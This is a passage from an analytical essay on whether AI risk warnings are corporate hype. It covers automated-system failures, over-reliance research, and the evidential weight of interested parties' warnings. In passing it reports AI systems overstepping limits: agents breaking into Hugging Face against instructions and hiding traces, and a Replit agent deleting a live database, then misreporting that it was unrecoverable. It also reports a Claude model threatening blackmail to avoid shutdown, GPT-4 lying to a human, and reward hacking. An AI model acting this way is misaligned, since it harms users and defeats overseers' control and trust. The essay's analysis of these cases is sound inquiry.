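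That was reasonable to say in 2022, but a system can be effective without working as intended. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 failed to stay inside their test but were very good at breaking into computers. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) lists loss of control and faulty products together under "risks from malfunctions". So evidence that a company can't make its system behave as intended could raise estimates of malfunction risk without much lowering estimates of loss-of-control risk.

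### From a sales claim to a harmed person

The argument that overrating causes harm has several steps, and each of them can fail.

The danger begins with a claim that the buyer cannot easily check. For example, a startup called ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could do their accounts. According to former employees, dozens of accountants were doing most of the work.

Organizations usually buy such a system to save money, and much of the saving comes from the people who used to do the work or check it. This is why an inflated claim about accuracy does more damage than an inflated claim about speed. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 applications a month. Its software gets 5 percent wrong, and a clerk who reviews every decision catches nine errors out of ten, so 5 wrong decisions get through. The seller's brochure gives an error rate of only 0.5 percent. At that rate the office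 could reassign the clerk and still expect 5 wrong decisions a month, so her job looks like a waste of money. It reassigns her, and 50 wrong decisions get through. The software is no worse than before, and the 45 extra errors get through because the office relied on the brochure's figure.

Human review can also stop working even when the reviewer is still there. In 2011, Idaho introduced a formula that set how much the state would pay for the care of people with developmental disabilities, and support for some of them suddenly fell drastically. Officials heard appeals, but a reviewer faced with a strange result would say that questioning it was beyond his authority and expertise.

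After that, errors have to go unnoticed long enough to hurt someone. When the ACLU asked Idaho how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. Only a class action revealed that the developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of mistakes in the data and built the formula from the rest.

Often customers notice that an overrated product isn't working and stop using it before it does worse damage. Some of ScaleFactor's customers found errors in their books and went back to human accountants. The MD Anderson cancer center spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, which IBM had promoted as a revolution in medicine, and cancelled the contracts with nothing to show for it.

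Another weakness of the argument is that the buyer may not have been fooled. Indiana automated its welfare system under a $1.4 billion contract, and the governor carried on even though denials of applications rose by 54 percent. Raji and colleagues attribute this to inflated stories about technology, but they also say that governments can use algorithms as a smokescreen for unpopular policies. A state that wants to spend less on welfare may not regard extra denials as a malfunction. If Indiana was such a state, the applicants needed a right to a human hearing, and more modest advertising would not have helped them.

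### Four systems and what happened afterwards

The best known of the older cases involves Michigan's unemployment agency. From 2013 to 2015 its MIDAS software accused people of benefit fraud, often with no human review, and it was wrong about more than 20,000 of them. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Michigan ended the fully automatic decisions in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

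Epic, a medical records software company, sold hospitals a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18 percent of all patients, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

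One reason the model performed poorly was that its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have sepsis, so a prescription is an excellent clue in old records, but it is useless as a warning on the ward because the doctor already suspects the illness. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The study shows that the tool was poor and that Epic's figures had overstated its performance. It doesn't show that anyone died as a result, since doctors were still looking after the patients and could diagnose sepsis without an alert.

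In May 2025 a retired judge overseeing part of a California insurance dispute, *Lacey v. State Farm*, ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. A lawyer at one firm had drafted an outline using language-model tools, some of them sold for legal work. The other firm used the outline in a brief without knowing where it came from, and nobody at either firm checked the references. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The judge wrote that the brief had half persuaded him until he looked up the cases.

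Hype is only part of the explanation. American courts had been fining lawyers for citing invented cases since 2023, so by 2025 a lawyer had little excuse for not knowing the risk. The two firms probably failed because each assumed the other had checked the citations.

Two months later the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then reported that he could not get the data back, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate the databases its agents use for testing from live ones.

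Lemkin's case fits Marcus's argument best, because an ordinary mistake became serious once the agent had permission to delete things. In Michigan, only the accused could see the errors, the state did not believe them, and the harm went on for two years. A judge caught the invented cases and a backup saved the database, so the damage was limited to a fine, some embarrassment and a disrupted weekend. The size of the harm seems to depend less on how bad the system is than on whether someone independent can notice the mistake and undo it. None of these cases comes near a catastrophe, and whether such failures could add up to one is a separate question.

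### Whether strong claims make people check less

The office that reassigned its clerk believed the brochure's claims. Researchers can test whether real people do this. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) separates reliance from trust, which is only an attitude. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or handing the system a decision it should not be making.

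*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) measured how often people changed their own answers to match a prediction program's after being told how accurate it was. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves affected how far they followed the program, and what they saw could change the effect of what they had been told. Exaggerated accuracy claims therefore do the most harm where users never find out whether the system was right. A programmer quickly learns that code doesn't run, but an official who rejects an honest applicant may never learn of the mistake.

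A system can also look more competent than it is without anyone making a claim about it. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers from a language model with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). Other experiments have found similar effects, including one on fact-checking in which people were more likely to accept a false claim when a language model had written an explanation supporting it.

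Regular use of AI doesn't seem to do much to prevent over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered science questions with an AI assistant. Those who used AI every week over-relied on it about 30 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for those who used it less. Asking participants how much they trusted the assistant also made little difference. But the same people ignored good advice from the assistant more than 40 percent of the time, which suggests that the public isn't simply gullible about AI.

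Training can even backfire. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a 2023 experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also had some training in how to use it. GPT-4 is old now, but the consultants' mistake was to trust it on a task it was bad at, and people could do the same with any model whose abilities are uneven.

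Disclaimers help if they carry information. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people were less likely to accept a model's wrong answer if it opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the wording. Explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources made people more likely to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

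A permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At best it makes people check everything, which someone who bought the system to save time is unlikely to do. Hedging in individual answers works only if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong, and that requires a model that is fairly good at judging its own answers.

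Most of these experiments use volunteers who sit at a screen and have little to lose. They are probably quite good evidence of how people read an answer, but weaker evidence of what happens in a hospital or a welfare office, where a manager decides how much time anyone has for checking.

### Why ordinary caution may be enough

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Marcus that people overrate AI, but they are much less worried about the result. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they call AI normal because they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

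They think the gap between AI's capability and its reliability protects people. A system that works well in a demonstration but fails one time in twenty is hard to sell for work in which failures are expensive. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to get from research to paying passengers because developers had to show that every improvement worked on real roads. Even where failures are less expensive, people adopt AI more slowly than the headlines suggest. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

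Narayanan and Kapoor also think that careless companies suffer in the market. Cruise, which put driverless cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The two also expect organizations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

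Their answer to Marcus's worry about access is least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives each person or program only the access it needs for its job. They also recommend making actions reversible and building in automatic cut-offs. Replit applied least privilege after the accident by keeping test databases away from live ones. The case supports both sides to some extent, because the remedy was well known and cheap, but the company had still sold the product without it.

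Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis model to show why hospitals are slow to adopt complicated AI, since errors like the one about antibiotics are hard to catch in testing. Raji and colleagues use it to make the opposite point, that hospitals bought a tool before anybody had tested it properly. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues published their results, so in this case the caution came after adoption.

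Slow adoption of the latest AI may not be much protection. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. They take this as evidence of caution. But Idaho's formula was not advanced AI either, and simple software can do a lot of damage if officials believe it is objective and stop listening to the people it is used to judge.

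Narayanan and Kapoor's point about markets works best when the buyer suffers from the errors. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers. Michigan's unemployed could not take their claims to another state, and some claimants went bankrupt while the agency did not. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in general. They say that companies race to cut corners on safety when somebody else pays for the accidents, and that regulation has to make the companies pay. They cite social media as an example of what happens when nobody can prove what caused the harm and regulators are slow to act. So market pressure should limit malfunction risk a good deal for cars and aircraft, but much less for welfare offices, landlords' screening tools and immigration departments.

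They also admit that a company might be so large that its failure could do enormous damage before the market punished it, for example if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. And they leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs a study of its own. Marcus expects unreliable systems to kill the most people in military use, where the victims of a mistake are not the army's customers and have no way to appeal.

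## The case that the warnings do not depend on company claims

Both the people who call the warnings hype and those who fear overrated products argue mainly about AI that people can already buy or test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear an AI that nobody has built. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI much cleverer than people would have drives of its own, would probably pursue ends nobody intended, and would have both a motive and the means to kill everyone. If they are right, the danger does not depend on how capable today's chatbots are.

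Yudkowsky and Soares reject the suspicion, common among readers, that warnings about AI are advertising for the companies building it. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on their book's website, they don't ask anyone to trust the executives, whom they accuse of telling Congress something different from what they write on their blogs. They argue that an executive's motives can show how far to trust the executive, but not how a machine smarter than people would behave. They would rather people ask whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses its makers.

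### An argument older than the companies

The argument grew out of the idea of a machine that improves itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

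Nick Bostrom worked out how such a machine could go wrong in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his best-known example, an AI told to make paper clips takes resources from everything else to make more of them, and fights the people who want to stop it because it couldn't make paper clips if they turned it off. The same year, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, the journalist Mark O'Connell (2026), who didn't believe such warnings, recalls spending months among people who were making them long before ChatGPT, when AI was still an abstract idea to almost everybody else.

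Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and that they advised Dario Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to build ever larger AI models. So the fears can't have started as a sales pitch for those companies. But if Altman and Amodei learned to fear AI partly from people like Yudkowsky, their agreement with him is not separate evidence that he is right.

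### Judging a claim by who gains from it

Rejecting a claim because of who benefits from it is a fallacy. C. S. Lewis called one version Bulverism, in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to hold his view. A commenter on essayist Freddie deBoer's newsletter raises it in defense of AI enthusiasts, arguing that they may believe in an AI utopia because they long to escape ordinary life, but that this would not make them wrong.

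*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the extinction threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and then asks why people make the claim. The only reason it gives for dismissing the threat is that earlier panics, such as the famine that writers predicted in the 1960s, proved wrong.

A record of false alarms is a fair reason to doubt a new warning at first, but the argument for it still has to be considered. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), argues that the moral of the boy who cried wolf is not that wolves don't exist. Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on why modern societies keep predicting that technology will destroy them, grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be considered separately. Its list of disasters that have not happened includes nuclear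 war, although the missiles that could be used in one still exist.

People who warn about AI look for hidden motives too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, promise at the start to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", though they later admit that they can't say in good faith whether any particular sceptic has a hidden agenda. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, defend the work of their company, Mechanize, against the claim that it will destroy the world. They would obviously like that claim to be false, but this doesn't refute their arguments any more than Anthropic's valuation refutes Bostrom's.

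A speaker's interest matters when the listener has to take a claim on trust. Suppose a company that makes flood barriers publishes a calculation showing that a village will flood. Anyone can check the calculation against the height of the river, so it doesn't matter who did it. If the company says only that its engineers are very worried, the villagers should take into account that it profits from selling barriers.

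Readers can check each step of Bostrom's argument, as they can with the calculation. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is more like the engineers' worry because it is a personal judgment, as are reports from inside the laboratories about how near they are to an AI that can improve itself. The reasons for the warnings therefore depend much less on the companies than do the numbers and dates that made the news in September.

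Yudkowsky and Soares also point to people who gain nothing from AI sales. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, according to Prospect, and on the BBC's *Newsnight* this September he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15 percent and described herself as an optimist. She was not an AI researcher, so her figure mainly shows that the worry had reached Washington.

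People with no stake in sales can have other interests. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, Andrew Ng argues that there are also incentives for doomsaying. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, have written a bestseller. Ng has an interest too, because he teaches AI to a large online audience that wants to learn to build it, so readers still have to examine the arguments.

### Whether today's systems are evidence about later ones

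The reply on the book's website is about motives. Whether and when anyone will build such a machine is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from present systems.

Both sides sometimes draw conclusions about future AI from current systems. Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, claims that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, which turns an observation about current models into a prediction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy warn sceptics against projecting the limits of current AI into the future, yet they write in the same paper that the best current systems don't seem to be hitting limits. If the successes of current systems are evidence about the future, their failures are too.

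El Louadi (2025) makes this objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He writes that sixty years after Good, nobody has observed a machine that keeps improving itself. Experiments designed to produce one made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, he says, and human researchers made every major advance in AI model design from 2023 to 2025. He concludes that people should become more sceptical of near-term catastrophe.

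How much the absence of an intelligence explosion should increase scepticism depends on what the theory predicted. Good's explosion starts only when a machine is better than people at designing machines, so its absence in 1985 proves nothing. Its absence in 2025, after companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars, is stronger evidence against predictions that it will happen by 2030, as is the failure of Vinge's deadline, but it is only weak evidence against a prediction for 2070.

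Barnett and colleagues complain that stories of doom are unfalsifiable and that the people who tell them have no standard argument for critics to answer. A theory that predicts no warning signs before the disaster can't be weakened by quiet years or supported by alarming ones. Someone who cites the Hugging Face attack as a sign of worse to come is treating present systems as evidence, and so has to count the disappointments too.

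Someone can discount company claims and still worry about AI risk. In July 2025 Brookings judged that companies were not very close to building a threatening AI, citing a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It still described building superintelligence before solving alignment as extremely risky. Some of its evidence is now out of date. It dismissed AI agents as glitchy, but Jesse Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that many programmers now mostly supervise agents that write the code. Updating the evidence brings the expected date of a threatening AI closer, but the reason for worrying about alignment stays the same.

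### Whether a dangerous machine needs goals of its own

Richard Seymour objects to the theory itself, whatever the timetable. He compares a language model to a thermostat, and writes in Jacobin that it does not persist over time and that any goals it had would be human purposes reflected in its design.

Brookings agrees with nearly all of this and still sees a danger. It argues that even superintelligent models would be tools that act only when people tell them to, and that their appearance of independent purpose is an illusion. The danger is that they can carry out instructions in ways people didn't intend. Developers once rewarded a program for scoring points in a racing game, expecting it to win, but it learned to go in circles collecting points. Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to solve a test that keeps bots off websites, and the model pretended to be a human with poor eyesight,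 although nobody had asked it to lie.

Bostrom's paper-clip machine has no purpose of its own in Seymour's sense either, since a person gave it the order. It becomes dangerous because of what it needs to carry out that order. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, calls these needs subgoals and considers survival the most dangerous. A plan can continue without the model itself persisting, because an agent is a language model that other software runs repeatedly, passing along notes on what has happened so far.

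According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour thinks the agents in the Hugging Face attack did what OpenAI had set them up to do, since it had given them tools and loosened their safety restrictions to see what they could do. But Phillips stresses that the agents had explicit directions not to access the web, and that they tried to cover their tracks.

Both descriptions seem accurate. The agents did not invent the aim of doing well in the test, but they broke an instruction while pursuing it. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. This is the pattern that Bostrom feared, on a small scale and with the safeguards turned down. A takeover would also require a system to keep this up against people trying to stop it, and the attack did not show that a system could do so.

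Because the victim reported the attack, nobody has to trust OpenAI to believe it happened. Other evidence of this kind comes from the companies. Brookings, for instance, cites Anthropic's own account of a Claude model that sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. Anyone who bases a warning on that account is trusting a company again, so the source discount applies.

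Andrew Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, gives a more technical reason for doubting that language models want anything. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, strengthening whatever earns a reward, so it is fair to say the program wants things. Brown argues that the people who run the industry formed their idea of AI around such programs, which beat human champions at Go but worked only in small, closed worlds. Language models came later and work differently. Companies now use reinforcement learning on language models too, which has narrowed the difference. The gains, though, have been in fields like mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, which suggests Brown is right that it is hard to train a machine this way for the whole messy world.

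### A shared outlook

People who warn about AI risk can be honest, have nothing to sell and still all be wrong in the same way. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes them as serious, sincere people who appear deeply invested in the idea that there is no limit to what AI can do. Salvaggio's *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) compares being a sceptic at an AGI conference to attending a church service for someone else's faith.

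Yudkowsky's history partly supports this case. According to Lee Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, he devoted himself as a teenager to bringing superintelligence into existence, hoping that it would fill "the stars with fun and wonder". He later decided that it would probably kill everyone. That speaks well of his honesty, since he gave up something he badly wanted. But he still believes, as the boosters do, that superintelligence is possible and would be immensely powerful. A long list of worried people is weaker evidence than it looks if many of them took this belief from the same few others.

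In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such beliefs in the academic literature. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. At least two of them read each paper. Many of the papers measure AI by contests against humans and infer general ability from the scores. A considerable number assume that more computing power will eventually produce consciousness or sentience, without explaining how. AGI remains poorly defined. Many also treat the date or probability of disaster as calculable, which makes guesses look precise. Almost none discuss the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on.

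The three reviewers conclude that these futures are closer to Brock's "wishful worries" than to plausible dangers that policymakers should put first. They list questions for readers to ask, including whether an author stands to gain from drawing attention to AI.

Their findings weaken some parts of the case much more than others. The argument doesn't require AI to be conscious, since the paper-clip machine needn't be. It does depend on chips and money, so a financial crash or a chip shortage could delay superintelligence for years. David Thorstad, whose paper is one of the few exceptions in the sample, argues that hardware is improving more slowly and that research is yielding less for the same effort. These are reasons to doubt a sudden leap, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be safe.

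Bareis and colleagues mostly show that authors have assumed something, not that the assumption is false. They also read only journal articles, which leaves out books like Bostrom's, and they concede that critics of the theory seem to publish elsewhere.

### Which discount the argument survives

Bostrom's argument does not depend on anything OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, or on Hubinger's 10 percent figure, so distrusting the companies is no reason to think less of it.

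If she also concludes that the companies have exaggerated how fast AI is improving, she has to expect superintelligence later, or be less sure that it will ever arrive. Her estimate of the risk in any fixed period, such as the next ten years, should then fall. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply gives her no reason to keep her estimate where it was, because the danger they describe begins only if somebody builds superintelligence.

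She may still want people to work on the problem now. Ng reportedly compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that people are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, which is more like planning to move to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe. They add that making AI safe could take longer than building it. In that case, a delay helps only if people use it to work on safety.

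## What a warning from an interested party is worth as evidence

Readers have to take Hubinger's estimate partly on trust, and he works for a company that sells AI. As with the roofer at the door, distrusting him should only return readers to what they believed before, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### The arithmetic of distrust

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds:

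odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the warning is if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. Suppose the reader's other evidence puts the danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If a company would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, and her estimate stays at 10 percent. If it would warn with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not, the ratio is 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, and her estimate rises to about 14 percent.

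Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. The makers of 90 of the dangerous ones issue warnings, and so do the makers of 540 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 630 warnings, 90 are about a real danger, or one in seven.

Someone who trusts the company less should raise the probability that it would warn about an imaginary danger from 0.6 towards 0.9, which brings her estimate of the risk from 14 percent back towards 10. Her estimate falls below 10 percent only if she thinks the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. For example, if she thinks it would warn with probability 0.5 about a real danger and 0.9 about an imaginary one, her estimate drops to just under 6 percent.

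The tobacco companies knew that smoking killed and denied it, but their example is weak support for those numbers. It suggests that perhaps the makers of truly dangerous products keep quiet, and only the makers of harmless ones brag about the danger. But the tobacco companies were hiding a harm that their customers were already suffering and could sue over. Anthropic's worst warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet, and they don't make this year's Claude any less useful to a bank. Anthropic can therefore issue them at little risk to its sales whether or not they are true, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1 and gives little reason to put it below 1.

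A company's silence would also be evidence, and with the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, it would lower the estimate from 10 percent to less than 3. Anyone who thinks Anthropic's warnings are not evidence must therefore think its silence would not have been evidence either.

Warnings that come from one source should also count only once. If Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon had reached their views separately, and each warning had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a 10 percent estimate of the risk to about 27 percent. But all three have worked at Anthropic, and Hubinger, as quoted by The State of AI, a website about the industry, wrote about what "we really do earnestly believe". If they are reporting one shared opinion, the estimate should rise only to about 14 percent.

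### When talk is cheap

The 0.6 is the weak point in this arithmetic, because nobody can look up how often a company would warn about a danger that doesn't exist. Economists have studied when a self-interested speaker is worth listening to. The classic paper on talk that carries no direct penalty for the speaker is *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

In a simple version of their model, the danger lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the true value. The public wants to act on that value, but the company wants the public to act as if the danger were 0.1 higher. If the company reported exact numbers, it would always add 0.1, the public would learn to subtract it, and exact reports would become worthless.

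A vaguer report can still be informative. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the public takes these words to mean 0.15 and 0.65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants the public to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low", and above 0.3 "high", so it has no reason to lie. But if the company wants the public to act on a figure 0.25 or more above the true one, even this two-word report is uninformative, and the public should ignore it.

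If a company always wanted people as frightened as possible, its warnings would be worth nothing as evidence, because it would give them whatever it believed. Anthropic probably isn't in that position. If everyone put the danger at 90 percent, governments would close the company down, so it has reason to want some fear but not too much. If so, its people might be worth believing when they say the danger is serious, but not when they put it at 10 percent rather than 4.

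*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, considers speakers who can hide facts but cannot lie about them, because someone can check. A wary buyer then assumes that whatever the seller leaves out is bad, so a seller with middling facts reveals them to avoid suspicion of worse. Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a less wary buyer can do well if she hears from several sellers whose interests conflict. The analysis applies to some questions about AI, such as whether a model broke into somebody's computer, but not to what a superintelligence would do in 2032, because no company has a fact about that to reveal or hide.

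What someone does can be more informative than what they say, provided a bluffer would lose more by doing it than a believer would. The idea comes from Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on why employers pay attention to diplomas. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to give up equity worth millions of dollars so that he could criticize the company. Coxon made a similar sacrifice by giving up unvested Anthropic shares. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to make either sacrifice.

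Altman gave up nothing by announcing in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, so a bluffer could have said the same, though this too looks like a sacrifice. He told *Fortune* that, with everything happening on safety, this was an "ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* calls the remark a dig at his rival and reports that OpenAI had already let it be known that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027.

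Even a real sacrifice shows only that the person believes what they say, and people have given up fortunes for false beliefs. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and in a group that size one or two might quit in alarm even if the danger were small. If fifty senior researchers quit in the same month and gave up unvested shares, that would be much stronger evidence, because unusual personalities could not easily explain it.

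### Executives who warn and executives who scoff

Most heads of technology companies play down fear of AI, whereas they would be spreading it if it sold their products. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven in a *New Yorker* profile. Nvidia was worth about $421 billion around the time ChatGPT came out and $3.4 trillion two years later, so a company can become enormously valuable in this market while its chief executive plays down the fear.

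Zuckerberg apparently thought warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

The executives who warn have mostly run OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, which exist to build the most powerful AI. A critic can say that she would expect this, because Microsoft can sell office software without claiming to change the course of history, while Anthropic needs investors to believe in something huge. A reputation for fearing AI might also be a good brand precisely because the other companies don't want it. So the record is evidence against the idea that fear helps anyone who sells AI, but it is weaker evidence about whether fear helps Anthropic.

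The timing of the warnings helps show whether they serve the company's financial interest. In October 2024, when Anthropic was raising a lot of money, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good the world could become if AI goes well. The same year he wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for praising the assets you own. According to The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, he has usually talked his book down. In September 2026, however, the loudest warnings came just before the biggest share sale in history, so the dates don't settle the question.

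Reports from inside Anthropic are harder to explain as marketing. Early in 2026, a director suggested a campaign to win public goodwill by promoting what AI might do for drug discovery, like those other technology giants ran in their boom years. Amodei refused, according to The Information, saying, "The stakes here are more existential." Anthropic then ran a television commercial during the World Cup that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

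Some investors objected to Amodei's warnings about AI. According to *屢發AI末世論 Anthropic上市前夕 傳要CEO轉口風免嚇壞市場*, a summary of The Information's reporting by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, one fund manager who had met the company wanted him to stop frightening everybody, and a major shareholder called him more like a religious leader than a chief executive. These investors had money at stake and thought the warnings were costing them some of it. If the warnings had been only advertising, Amodei would probably have listened to them.

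The public doesn't seem to like the warnings. Smith thinks the fears are sincere, and points out that Amodei and Musk, who are more worried than Altman, have pushed harder for a slowdown. He also thinks a company that wanted people to take safety seriously would talk about terrorists using AI to make a virus, which ordinary people find much easier to believe than a threat from superintelligence.

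Hostility to AI can hurt the companies that develop it. Politicians who are anxious about jobs, electricity bills and AI in general may pause its development or stop companies building data centers, which Anthropic needs as much as anyone. Extinction talk is only one source of that anxiety, and probably not the largest.

### Reasons to think that fear sells

People who suspect that the warnings are marketing can point out that years of warnings have not deterred Anthropic's investors. In the late spring of 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and several investors told TechCrunch (*Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei shrugs off doubts*, 2026) that they and others had wanted to buy far more than was on offer.

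Better models could explain both Anthropic's rising value and its warnings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* that as powerful AI came closer, he had wanted to say things "more forcefully, more publicly". If that is true, the company's value would rise as its warnings grew stronger, even if the warnings attracted no investment. Nvidia's share price rose while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was offering reassurances about AI, which suggests that investors were paying for growth.

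Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He runs a direct competitor, OpenAI, which once held back GPT-2, so his charge needs the same discount as the warnings do. Still, the charge is plausible when a company withholds a model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of what hackers could do with it. The company lost some sales, but the model got a great deal of attention, and a company that was bluffing might accept that trade. Independent testers could examine how dangerous the model really was.

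Altman's record is the best example of statements that follow the speaker's interests. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023, with ChatGPT a worldwide success, he didn't think people would go extinct and thought it was "going to be great". His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

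An opportunist could have said all of this, since fear was useful for recruiting idealists to a nonprofit and less useful for selling subscriptions. But a sincere person could have said it too. He might have calmed down as he watched ChatGPT mostly do what people asked, then worried again after agents from his own company broke into Hugging Face. Because both explanations fit about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and neither his fears nor his reassurances should change anyone's estimate of the risk much. What he said in 2015 may be an exception, because he had less to gain then.

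Some experiments have also found that warnings attract people. *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (Brad Bushman and Angela Stack, 1996) found that warning labels increased interest in violent television programs. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope, 2013) found that a warning in an advertisement could put people off at first but make them more willing to buy after a delay, because it made the advertiser seem honest.

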